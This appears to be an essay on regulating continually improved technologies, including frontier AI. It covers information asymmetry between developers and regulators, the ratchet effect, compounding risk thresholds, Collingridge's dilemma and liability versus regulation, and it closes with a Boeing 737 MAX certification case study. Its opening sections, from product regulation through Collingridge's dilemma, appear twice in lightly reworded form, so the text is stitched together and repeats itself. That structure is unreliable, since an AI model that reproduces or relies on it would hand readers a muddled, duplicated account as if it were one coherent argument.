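# Regulating Technologies That Keep Being Scaled and Improved: What Developers Know and Regulators Do Not

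## Why a technology that keeps changing is hard to regulate as a product

Product regulation is the branch of public law under which a government agency decides whether a firm may sell something, and on what conditions. In the simplest case, the firm settles on a design, tests it and sends the results to the agency. If the agency approves, the firm sells copies of that design. For example, the tablet a patient swallows ten years later has the same ingredients, in the same doses, as the tablets in the original trials. A product with a fixed design that a firm can test once and an agency can approve before sale is a discrete product. Lawyers and economists use the term approval regulation for laws that require a firm to test its product and get permission before it may proceed.

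Other technologies never reach a final design. A satellite operator keeps launching satellites, a software company releases a new version every few weeks, and an AI developer trains a larger model or gives an existing one new tools. Because developers keep enlarging or changing these continually improved technologies, what people are using soon differs from what the reviewers examined, and an approval may apply to a version that is no longer in use.

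An agency can respond by reviewing every change, which is slow and expensive if changes come weekly. It can review only material changes, meaning those large enough under some stated rule to require a new review. Or it can keep monitoring the product after approval. All three options depend on facts that the developer has and the agency mostly lacks, which economists call an information asymmetry. Makers of medicines also know more than their regulators, but trials narrow that gap, and it stays narrow as long as the drug doesn't change. When a technology is continually improved, each new release widens the gap again.

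### What the regulator does not know

Much of what the agency does not know concerns what the developer could build or release next, given what already works in its laboratory. Engineers with a working prototype know this months before anyone outside the firm does, so an agency drafting a rule for the current version may be writing it for something the firm is about to replace.

The agency also has little information about the scaling path, meaning how a developer can make a technology larger or more capable, such as by adding satellites or computing power. Some harms depend on how many units are in use, so no test of a single unit could reveal them. *AI Is Not A Product*, an essay on AI policy, gives smartphones as an example. If smartphones and social media did damage teenagers' mental health, the cause was their spread among children and the way many services worked together. A reviewer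 who examined the first iPhone, or any single app, would have found little to object to.

A developer also knows what it ultimately wants the technology to become. It may see its present product as a step toward something quite different, and an agency that knew this would ask different questions about the product. Test results would not reveal this. An agency can also know a developer's long-term aims without knowing its near-term plans, or the reverse. For example, a founder can announce a grand purpose in public while the agency does not know what the firm will release in the spring.

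Even an agency with full access to a developer's plans would have trouble with a platform technology, to which the developer or others can add functions that nobody foresaw at approval. A use or capability added after release is called an add-on function. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) described this problem for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers offer these models to anyone, and other firms build them into their own products, possibly in safety-critical sectors. New techniques can also make a model more capable after its release, so the risk from a model already on the market can rise even if its developer has sold nothing new.

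Versatile technologies were hard to regulate before AI. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how societies have managed new hazards since the 1970s, puts them among the hardest cases. When the same capability can help or harm depending on its use, rules aimed at the technology tend to be ineffective, and officials have to regulate the users, who are many, hard to monitor and often protected by rights that courts take seriously. Fixed legal definitions also work poorly. When legislators tried to ban cloning and stem-cell research, researchers made small advances that the definitions in the laws didn't cover. With AI, the good and bad uses may be impossible to separate. *AI Is Not A Product* observes that the knowledge and teaching skill that make a model a good tutor for children also make it useful to a criminal who wants instruction.

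### Hidden information, hidden action and shared ignorance

Economists distinguish two kinds of information asymmetry, which matters here because they have different remedies. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, considered a "principal" who depends on the decisions of a better-informed "agent", as a regulator depends on those of a firm.

Hidden information is something the agent has observed and the principal has not. Arrow's example is a factory in a planned economy. Its managers know how much it could produce, but the central planners do not, and the managers have reason to keep quiet because a lower target is easier to meet. Hidden action is something the agent does that the principal does not observe. Arrow's example is a polluter whose conduct no authority can fully monitor. The authority may see dead fish, but it cannot infer from them what the firm did, because the state of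 the river also depends on weather and other polluters. A developer has hidden information if it has an unpublished test showing what the next version can do, and it takes hidden action if it quietly skips a safety test.

Regulators usually know neither a firm's inherent costs nor how hard its manager works to reduce them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), the background paper to that year's economics prize, sets out the standard model of this problem, which Tirole built with Jean-Jacques Laffont. A firm's production cost is C = β − e, where β is the firm's inherent cost and e is its manager's effort to reduce it. The regulator sees only C. A cost of 80 could come from a firm with hard conditions and a diligent manager (100 − 20) or from a firm with easy conditions and a lazy one (90 − 10).

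Laffont and Tirole's solution is to let the firm choose from a menu of contracts. One pays a fixed price and lets the firm keep whatever it saves, while others reimburse part of its costs. A firm that knows it is efficient picks the fixed price, which reveals its efficiency to the regulator. The regulator pays for this information because the efficient firm keeps an extra profit, called its "information rent".

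That works for one round, but suppose the regulator returns for a second and cannot commit in advance to the terms it will offer. If it learned in the first round that the firm is efficient, it will offer terms that take away the extra profit. The firm foresees this and hides its efficiency from the start. Laffont and Tirole proved that in this setting no first-round contract can get every type of firm to reveal how efficient it is. This is the ratchet effect, which Arrow's factory managers also faced when a good result raised their target.

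The proof concerns the cost of a known service, so it applies to safety only by analogy, but the analogy is worrying. A continually improved technology needs repeated review, and a developer that shows its regulator how capable the next version could be may expect stricter terms at the next review. One remedy in the economic literature is for the regulator to commit to infrequent reviews, so that the firm has time to profit from what it does well. But safety seems to require frequent reviews when a technology changes every month.

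In cases of hidden information and hidden action, somebody inside the firm knows the answer, but often a regulator faces a question that nobody there can answer. Anderljung and colleagues warned that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably in a new model, and that its developer may fail to detect them. An agency that compels disclosure can get the developer's test results, and if it can also get logs and send inspectors, it can learn what the developer did. But it cannot learn from the firm's records what the firm never found out. When the developer doesn't know either, somebody has to produce new knowledge by running further tests, releasing the technology to a few users before many, or watching what happens in use. A regulator therefore needs some idea of which problem it faces, because requiring reports from a firm that does not understand its own product will produce honest reports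 of little value.

### Two invented examples

The arithmetic of continual change is simple, and two made-up cases show most of it.

In the first, a rule requires a new review whenever a change raises the risk of a technology by more than 5 percent. The developer issues 24 updates, each of which raises the risk by 3 percent. No update reaches the threshold, so no review takes place. But the increases multiply:

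1.03^24 ≈ 2.03

The risk has doubled without anyone breaking the rule. This can happen even if the developer isn't trying to avoid the rule, but a developer could also deliberately split a 6 percent change into two 3 percent changes to get the same exemption.

The obvious fix is to compare each update with the last version the agency reviewed, instead of the version just before it. Two updates then compound to about 6.1 percent (1.03² ≈ 1.061) and trigger a review, so the developer faces 12 reviews over the 24 updates. Whether that is tolerable depends on what a review costs. Someone still has to measure the 3 percent, which is the harder problem. Real risks rarely come with such a number, and the developer is best placed to estimate it.

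In the second case, a technology's capability doubles every 4 months and the agency takes 12 months to decide on an application. By the day of the decision there have been three doublings:

2^(12/4) = 8

By the time the agency rules, the developer has a version 8 times as capable as the one under review. If the agency cut its review from a year to 6 months, the factor would still be about 2.8. The example simplifies by treating capability as a single quantity that grows at a steady pace, and a version 8 times as capable need not be 8 times as dangerous. The law can also forbid the developer to release anything newer until the agency decides. Customers would then use only versions the agency has examined, but they would wait a year for improvements that may include safety fixes. The developer may meanwhile use the newer version internally, which a rule about sales would not cover.

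*Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2009 study by the US Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, which found that 16 federal rules took about 4 years on average to complete. The quickest took about a year and the slowest nearly 14. Writing a rule is a bigger job than deciding one application, so approval times are not directly comparable. But a hypothetical technology that doubled in capability every 4 months would double 12 times in 4 years, making it 4,096 times as capable. Cohen and colleagues attribute part of the delay to procedure. Successive reforms have added steps, and well-funded companies use the comment process to stall rules or prepare lawsuits against them. They argue that regulators could be a good deal faster if legislators changed the process.

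### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known statement of the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out his argument that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know that it has or will have them and can still change it. Collingridge held that these conditions seldom occur together. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but too little is known about its harms to justify changing it. In Collingridge's words, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow."

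Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could have altered its design or its use with little trouble, but no one could have predicted smog or the effects of lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the effects, but by then other technologies had developed around the car, so changing it meant changing them too. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Writers on AI policy describe a similar problem, which they call the evidence dilemma.

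Collingridge thought trying to improve forecasting was hopeless and focused on the late stage instead. He argued that decisions about technology should be easy to correct, meaning that mistakes can be discovered quickly and cheaply and undone at little cost. This requires monitoring, by which he meant continuously searching a decision's real consequences for error. Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that later writers often reduce his advice to this, though he also recommended keeping several technical options open, managing entrenchment and preferring many small units to a few very large ones.

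Croy objects that flexibility costs money, as Collingridge admitted, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be. If it was impossible in 1908 to foresee air pollution, it was also impossible to budget for monitoring it. I think the objection is right, but it doesn't resolve the dilemma and only makes it harder to escape.

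## Why a technology that keeps changing is hard to regulate as a product

Product regulation is the branch of public law under which a government agency decides whether a firm may sell something, and on what conditions. In the simplest case, the firm settles on a design, tests it and sends the results to the agency. If the agency approves, the firm makes and sells copies of that design. Medicine tablets are a good example. A tablet that a patient swallows ten years after the original trials has the same ingredients, in the same doses, as the tablets tested in them. Such a tablet is a discrete product, meaning that it has a fixed design that a firm can test once and an agency can approve before sale. Approval regulation requires a firm to test its product and get permission before proceeding.

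Other technologies never reach a final design. A satellite operator keeps launching satellites, a software company releases a new version every few weeks, and an AI developer trains a larger model or gives an existing one new tools. These are continually improved technologies, which their developers keep enlarging or changing. What people use soon differs from what reviewers examined, so an approval may cover a version no longer in use.

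An agency can respond by reviewing every change, which is slow and expensive if changes come weekly. It can review only material changes, meaning those large enough under some stated rule to require a new review. Or it can keep monitoring the technology after approval. All three options depend on facts that the developer has and the agency mostly lacks, which economists call an information asymmetry. Makers of medicines also know more than their regulators do, but trials narrow that gap, and it stays narrow as long as the medicine doesn't change. When a technology is continually improved, the gap widens again with each release.

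### What the regulator does not know

Much of the information the agency lacks is about the future, including what the developer could build or release next given what already works in its laboratory. Engineers with a working prototype know this months before anyone outside the firm, so the agency may be drafting a rule for a version the firm is about to replace.

The agency also knows little about the scaling path, which is how a developer can make a technology larger or more capable, for example by adding satellites or computing power. Some harms depend on how many units are in use, so no test of a single unit could reveal them. *AI Is Not A Product*, an essay on AI policy, gives smartphones as an example. If smartphones and social media did damage teenagers' mental health, the cause was their spread among children and the combined effect of many services. A reviewer who had examined the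 first iPhone, or any one app, would have found little to object to.

The developer also knows what it ultimately wants the technology to become. A firm may regard its present product as a stage on the way to something quite different, and an agency that knew this would ask different questions about the product. Test results do not reveal these aims. An agency that knows the aims may still lack the developer's other knowledge. For example, a founder can publicly announce a grand purpose while the agency does not know what the firm will release in the spring.

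An agency with full access to the developer's plans would still have trouble regulating a platform technology, because the developer or other people can build functions on it that nobody foresaw at approval. An add-on function is a use or capability that someone adds after release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers offer these models widely, and other firms build them into their own products, possibly in safety-critical sectors. New techniques can also make a model more capable after its release, so its risk can rise even if the developer releases nothing new.

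Versatile technologies were hard to regulate even before AI. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how societies have managed new hazards over several decades, puts them among the hardest cases. When the same capability can help or harm depending on its use, rules aimed at the technology tend to be ineffective. Officials then have to regulate the users, who are numerous, hard to monitor and likely to be protected by civil liberties. Legal definitions also go out of date. When legislators tried to ban cloning and stem-cell research, researchers soon made advances that the wording did not cover. With AI, it may be impossible to separate the good uses from the bad. *AI Is Not A Product* observes that the general knowledge and teaching skill that make a model a good tutor for children also make it useful to a dangerous criminal.

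### Hidden information, hidden action and shared ignorance

Economists distinguish two kinds of information asymmetry, and the distinction matters here because the remedies differ. *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) considered a "principal" whose welfare depends on the decisions of a better-informed "agent". In regulation, the regulator is the principal and the firm is the agent.

Hidden information is something the agent has observed and the principal has not. In Arrow's example, the managers of a factory in a planned economy know how much it could produce, but the central planners do not. The managers have reason to keep quiet, because a lower target is easier to meet. Hidden action is something the agent does unobserved. Arrow mentions a polluter whose conduct no authority can fully monitor. Even if the authority sees dead fish, it cannot infer what the firm did, because the state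 of a river also depends on weather and other polluters. A developer has hidden information when an unpublished test shows what its next version can do, and it takes hidden action when it quietly skips a safety test.

Regulators usually face both together. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), the background paper to that year's economics prize, sets out the standard model, which Tirole built with Jean-Jacques Laffont. A firm's production cost is C = β − e, where β is the firm's inherent cost of doing the work and e is its manager's effort to save money. The regulator sees C but not β or e. A cost of 80 could come from a firm with hard conditions and a diligent manager (100 − 20) or one with easier conditions and a lazy manager (90 − 10).

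Laffont and Tirole's solution is to let the firm choose from a menu of contracts. One pays a fixed price and lets the firm keep whatever it saves, while others reimburse part of its costs. The most efficient firm picks the fixed price, which reveals to the regulator that its costs are low. The regulator pays for this information by letting the efficient firm keep extra profit, called an "information rent".

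That works for one round. If the regulator will set terms again and cannot commit to them in advance, it will use what it learned in the first round to take away an efficient firm's extra profit. The firm foresees this and hides its efficiency from the start. Laffont and Tirole proved that in this setting no first-round contract can get every type of firm to reveal how efficient it is. This is called the ratchet effect, and Arrow's factory managers faced the same problem when good results raised their targets.

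The proof concerns the cost of a known service, so applying it to safety is an analogy, though a worrying one. A continually improved technology needs repeated review, and a developer that shows its regulator what the next version could do may expect stricter terms next time. One remedy the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences mentions is for the regulator to commit to infrequent reviews, so that the firm has time to profit from what it does well. But safety seems to require frequent reviews for a technology that changes every month.

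Often nobody inside the firm knows the answer, whereas hidden information and hidden action both assume that somebody does. Anderljung and colleagues warned that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably in a new model and can go undetected. An agency that compels disclosure can get the developer's test results, and if it can also get logs and send inspectors, it can learn what the developer did. But it cannot get facts that the files do not contain, so a firm that does not understand its own product can report honestly and still tell the agency very little. When the developer does not know either, somebody has to produce new knowledge by running further tests, releasing the technology to a few users before many, or watching what happens in use. A regulator therefore needs some idea of which of these problems it has.

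### Two invented examples

The arithmetic of continual change is simple, and two made-up cases show most of it.

Imagine a rule that requires a new review whenever a change raises the risk of a technology by more than 5 percent. The developer issues 24 updates, each of which raises the risk by 3 percent. No update reaches the threshold, so no review takes place. But the increases multiply:

1.03^24 ≈ 2.03

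The risk has doubled without anyone breaking the rule. This can happen even if the developer isn't trying to evade the rule, although a developer could also deliberately split a 6 percent change into two 3 percent changes to get the same exemption.

The obvious fix is to compare each update with the last version the agency reviewed, instead of the version just before it. Two updates then compound to about 6.1 percent (1.03^2 ≈ 1.061) and trigger a review, so the developer faces 12 reviews over the 24 updates. Whether that is tolerable depends on what a review costs. This fix also doesn't solve the harder problem of measuring the 3 percent. Real risks rarely come with such a number, and the developer is best placed to estimate it.

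Now imagine a technology whose capability doubles every 4 months, and an agency that takes 12 months to decide on an application. By the day of the decision there have been three doublings:

2^(12/4) = 8

The agency rules on a version one eighth as capable as the one the developer now has. If it cut its review to 6 months, the developer's version would still be about 2.8 times as capable as the one under review. The example simplifies by treating capability as a single quantity that grows at a steady pace, and a version 8 times as capable need not be 8 times as dangerous. The law can also forbid the developer to release anything newer until the agency decides. Customers then use only what the agency has examined, but they wait a year for improvements that may include safety fixes. Meanwhile, the developer may be using the newer version internally, which product regulation does not reach,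 according to *AI Is Not A Product*.

Twelve months is short by government standards. *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2009 study by the US Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, which found that 16 federal rules had taken about 4 years on average to complete, with a range from about a year to nearly 14. Writing a rule is a bigger job than deciding one application, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, a technology on the invented schedule would double 12 times in those 4 years and become 4,096 times as capable. Cohen and colleagues put part of the blame on procedure, because successive reforms have added steps and well-funded companies know how to use the public comment process to prepare a lawsuit against a rule. On their account, regulators could be much faster if legislators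 changed the process.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known statement of the timing problem comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Croy (1996) lays out the argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. People can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about or foresee them while they can still change the technology. Collingridge held that this seldom happens. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but people know too little about the harms to justify changing it. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow."

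Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed its design or use, but no one could have predicted its effects on the air or the problem of lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the effects, but other technologies had developed around the car, so changing it meant changing them too. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Writers on AI policy call a similar problem the evidence dilemma.

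Collingridge thought better forecasting was hopeless and looked for ways to keep technologies easy to change. He argued that decisions about technology should be easy to correct, meaning that mistakes can be discovered quickly and undone at little cost. This requires monitoring, which for Collingridge meant continuously searching for error in a decision's real consequences. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that later writers often reduce his advice to monitoring, though he also recommended keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few very large ones.

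Croy objects that flexibility costs money, as Collingridge admitted, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be. If nobody could have foreseen air pollution in 1908, nobody could have budgeted for monitoring it either. This objection weakens the case for flexibility as a remedy more than it weakens the dilemma itself.

The historical record makes the dilemma look less severe. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that industrial democracies have brought many technological risks under control, often because new machines caused harm in familiar ways, such as by emitting exhaust gases that chemists already understood. The dangers of civil aviation and nuclear power were harder to calculate, but engineers built redundant protections into equipment, procedures and training, and strict control met no serious political opposition.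 The article adds that knowledge of such complex systems is poorest just after a significant innovation and improves as operators gain experience with a stable or standardised design.

Continual improvement deprives regulators of a stable period in which to learn about a technology. Information becomes scarce again with each new version, while the technology remains entrenched. By the fifth version of a successful technology, millions of people may rely on it and other firms may have built their businesses on it, so the agency has to regulate something that is still unfamiliar but already hard to remove.

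Some knowledge of a technology's consequences usually carries over when the technology changes. In Croy's own example, people in 1990 could forecast the consequences of the electric car far better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast those of the car. Nearly all of the knowledge carries over after a small software repair, but much less does after a change that gives the technology new abilities. Updates can even help correct faults. A software developer may be able to withdraw a bad version overnight if somebody notices the fault and customers do not yet depend on that version.

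### Leaving it to the courts

If the firm knows more than the regulator, a government could leave the safety decisions to the firm and make it pay for any damage, an approach called liability. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984) lists four factors that should decide between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm in full, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

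A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), compares the two formally. A firm spends x on care, the probability of an accident p(x) falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. The socially best x minimises x + p(x)h. A firm that knows h and is certain to pay for it will choose that x out of self-interest, without any official having to learn anything. A regulator who knows only the average harm across firms has to set one standard for all, which is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones.

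The case for liability weakens when the firm would not in fact pay. Let y be the firm's assets and q the chance that anyone sues. The firm now minimises

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

If a firm with $100 million in assets could cause $1 billion in harm and has an even chance of being sued for it, the firm behaves as if the harm were $50 million, a twentieth of the actual amount (the figures are invented). Shavell did not think such cases were rare. Even a large firm can cause more harm than its assets can cover, and a firm may escape being sued because the harm is hard to trace to its source or is spread thinly across many people, as health and environmental harms often are.

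The journal version, Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), concludes that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that using both is generally best. A minimum standard makes firms take more care if they would otherwise take too little, and the threat of paying damages leads the riskier ones to exceed it. The standard can then be lower than if it were used alone. If firms expect to pay for only a small part of the harm, though, liability adds nothing, and only the standard makes them take more care.

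Liability has a clear advantage for a continually improved technology because it needs no review. It applies to whichever version did the harm, including one released yesterday. But harm is harder to trace when the technology is a platform, since the fault may lie in the original, in an update or in another firm's add-on function. *AI Is Not A Product* raises the opposite concern, that liability could deter too much. Strict liability, which applies even to a careful firm, might stop developers from releasing an autonomous AI system at all, because they cannot predict in detail what it will do and courts give them no credit for the people it helps.

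Once the possible harm exceeds everything the firm owns, the firm has nothing more to lose if the harm grows. A developer whose next version could do ten times as much damage as the last may therefore have no more reason to be careful than before. Shavell also found that a firm that underestimates the harm takes even less care. In that version of his model, the regulator knew the true size of the harm and could correct for the firm's mistake by setting a higher standard. With a new version of a fast-changing technology, the regulator may not have a better estimate than the firm.

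## The Boeing 737 MAX: a change made after the safety assessment

The Boeing 737 MAX is a short-haul airliner that entered service in May 2017. Two of them crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, false readings from a sensor activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software that kept pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control.

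The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation in the United States, had spent nearly five years certifying the aircraft. It could have demanded any test result or design document, since Boeing could not sell the aircraft without its approval. But Boeing assessed the hazards of MCAS and then, a year before the approval, made the system much stronger. The FAA engineers responsible for certifying the flight controls did not know about the change.

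The most detailed account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff wrote after collecting about 600,000 pages of records. Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But many of the House report's technical findings match those in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), which experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities wrote.

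### A 1967 design and the rule for changing it

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative. The original sat low to the ground because passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews loaded luggage by hand. That became a problem in 2010, when Airbus announced a version of its A320 with engines expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15 percent. An industry analyst estimated that developing a new Boeing aircraft would cost about $10 billion, and fitting new engines to the 737 about $3 billion. Boeing chose the new engines after learning that American Airlines was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. The engines were too large to hang where the old ones had, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up, which made the nose more likely to pitch up in some manoeuvres.

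Under the US changed product rule (14 CFR 21.101), a manufacturer that alters an approved design must show that the change, and any area the change affects, meets the safety regulations in force when it applies for approval. It need not reassess the rest of the design. It can also ask to meet an older regulation, for example by showing that the newer one would add little safety or would be impractical. The MAX therefore had to meet some regulations dating from 1967 and others from the 2010s.

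Boeing's 2012 application listed 201 significant changes from the previous 737, and the FAA ruled that together they made the MAX a significantly changed product. Boeing then sought exceptions, including one that would let it leave out a modern crew-alerting system, which displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. Such systems had been common in new airliner types since 1982. In an internal presentation obtained by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing staff planned to argue that the cost was out of proportion to the gain in safety, and the FAA accepted that argument. Some experts believe the system would have reduced the pilots' confusion in the two MAX crashes.

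The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule, and that the rule worked for discrete changes. But it did not adequately cover the cumulative effects of those changes, because it did not require anyone to analyse all the interactions across the whole aircraft. The changes could each pass without anyone examining their combined effect, much as small updates can each fall below a threshold.

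A range of experts consistently told a special committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation that reviewing the MAX as an entirely new type would not have meant more rigorous scrutiny or a safer aircraft. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX told a Senate committee that this was "utterly incorrect", since a new type would have had to meet many regulations that the MAX avoided. I think both views are partly right. A new type would probably have had better crew alerts. But Boeing strengthened MCAS four years into the certification process, and a review of a new type can also miss a late change if nobody reopens the earlier analysis.

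### How MCAS grew

The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) traces MCAS to the size and position of the new engines, which would otherwise have made the MAX handle differently from earlier 737s. In a test manoeuvre called a high-speed wind-up turn, pilots felt the resistance slacken as they pulled back on the control column, but FAA rules require a smooth response. Boeing first tried small metal vanes on the wings. When these did not solve the problem, it turned to software.

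MCAS lowered the aircraft's nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small adjustable wing at the tail. The first version could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only when the aircraft was turning hard enough to produce a high G-force and the wing was meeting the oncoming air at a steep angle, known as a high angle of attack. Airline pilots almost never fly like that.

Boeing assessed what would happen if this version activated by mistake. In a simulator in 2012, one test pilot recognised and dealt with the fault in about 4 seconds. Another took more than 10 seconds and found the result "catastrophic", a term the FAA uses for failures likely to kill several people. Boeing assumed pilots would respond in 4 seconds, in line with FAA guidance, and did not rate the failure as severe enough to require a second sensor. The Joint Authorities Technical Review later found no studies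 supporting the FAA's guidance on reaction times.

In early 2016 test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly when it approached a stall at low speed. On March 30 the programme's leaders approved a redesign that let MCAS act at low speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original limit. The limit was raised because a control surface has less effect in slower air. Boeing also dropped the requirement for high G-force before MCAS could activate, since a slow approach to a stall involves none. A single wrong reading of the angle of attack could now trigger MCAS during an ordinary climb after take-off.

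The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Jetways and birds sometimes damage these sensors, which sit on the outside of the fuselage. Boeing had built an MCAS with more safeguards for a military tanker. That version used at least two sensors, made only one movement per activation and had less power over the nose, and the tanker's pilots could override it by pulling back on the controls.

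The version of MCAS on the MAX could also activate repeatedly, moving the stabiliser again if the pilot corrected it and the sensor still showed a steep angle. A Boeing test pilot ran into this in June 2016, and engineers met nine days later to discuss it. They also considered a faulty sensor, and concluded that no redesign was needed because other systems would react and crews could manage. Boeing later told the House committee that its experts had relied on "well-understood piloting techniques". When Indonesian investigators tested repeated activations in a simulator after the crash, two without a correction left the control column too heavy to move. MCAS activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight.

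### What reached the FAA

Boeing told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it had not hidden MCAS. It said it had identified the system to the FAA over many years, described it as new, and stated many times that its range now included low speeds. FAA staff had also seen the stronger version in flight tests, according to Boeing. The committee accepted that Boeing had given the FAA information about MCAS, including some that called it new, but it criticized how Boeing presented the system and who heard about the changes.

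In 2013 a group of Boeing employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function could bring "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the speed trim system, an existing function that also moved the stabiliser. This was technically true, but the inspector general of the Department of Transportation found that FAA engineers gave MCAS no special attention, partly because Boeing presented it this way. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* quotes the inspector general's finding that Boeing submitted no certification documents detailing the 2016 change.

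| What Boeing knew | Since when | Who at the FAA knew before certification |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS existed and worked at high speed | 2012 | Certification staff, from brief mentions |
| A slow reaction by the pilot could be catastrophic | November 2012 | Nobody, as far as the House committee could find |
| MCAS relied on one sensor | December 2015 at the latest | Unclear; Boeing's certification papers would not have alerted technical staff |
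| MCAS also worked at low speed | March 2016 | Flight-test staff, but not key certification engineers or the staff who approved pilot training |

People inside the FAA knew about the extension to low speeds. They had no duty to tell the colleagues who would have understood its importance, and those colleagues had no reason to ask. Knowledge was also scattered inside Boeing. The chief project engineer told the House committee that when he approved MCAS, he did not know that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had reacted so slowly.

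The FAA did not review MCAS in detail until January 2019, after the first crash. Its draft report found gaps in what Boeing had supplied but no "noncompliances". This finding is troubling because the agency already had the legal power to see everything. No rule required Boeing or the FAA to reassess the accumulated design after MCAS changed, so the FAA could certify the plane using an analysis of an earlier version of the software.

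### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

US law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who are supposed to represent the agency's interests. Most countries do something similar, since manufacturers employ far more specialists than regulators do. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

The FAA at first kept the authority to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS. It delegated approval of the first to Boeing in December 2016 and of the second in January 2017, two months before certification. In 2015, one of the Boeing employees with delegated authority had asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. At least four of these employees prepared, reviewed or received internal documents recording the 10-second reaction, and the House committee found no sign that any of them told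 the FAA. Boeing explained that no specific requirement obliged it to share the result.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review held that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged. However, the FAA office overseeing Boeing had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had limited experience of key technical aspects of the MAX. The review also heard reports of undue pressure on the Boeing employees doing the FAA's work. Delegation narrows the gap between what a developer and its regulator know only if the delegates pass on what they learn, and these delegates depended on Boeing for their careers.

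### The pilot manuals

Boeing had designed the MAX so that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to it without simulator training, which saved airlines money. On the morning that Boeing's managers approved the stronger MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed the FAA to ask whether Boeing could remove mention of MCAS from the flight crew operations manual. An FAA official agreed, and later told investigators that nobody had mentioned the changes to MCAS (Insurance Journal, 2020). The House committee could not establish whether the pilot knew of the redesign when he sent the email. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS, but a jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

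Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, defended the omission before the committee, arguing that manuals should contain only what pilots need to fly the aircraft. His argument has some merit, because an overlong manual is also a hazard. But the omission left the FAA board that decides on training without full information about MCAS, and most crews had never heard of the system when Lion Air 610 took off.

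### Maintenance and crew response

Other people's mistakes contributed to the crash of Lion Air flight 610. The day before the crash, a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor from a Florida repair firm whose licence the FAA later revoked. The mechanic's photographs, supposedly of the repair, showed a different aircraft. MCAS activated on the next flight, and the crew survived because an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told them to use two switches to cut power to the stabiliser. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the crew of flight 610 did not know what had saved the previous crew.

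The Ethiopian crew did use the switches, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the stabiliser back by hand, and power to the stabiliser later came back on. Ethiopia's final report (2022) attributed the crash to MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board and its French counterpart objected that the report included too little about the crew's performance.

Better maintenance or a quicker crew might have prevented either crash, but Boeing's safety case assumed that ordinary crews would recognise the fault within seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board studied all three flights on which MCAS activated wrongly and found that none of the crews responded as Boeing had assumed. It also found that Boeing had never tested how pilots would cope with the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off at the same time.

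### The 2020 reform and what auditors found

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019. The FAA (2022), reviewing the aircraft's return to service, listed three faults first: MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and its power over the stabiliser. Boeing rewrote the software to compare both sensors and to act only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. Senate Commerce Committee staff reported that, during this second review, Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure.

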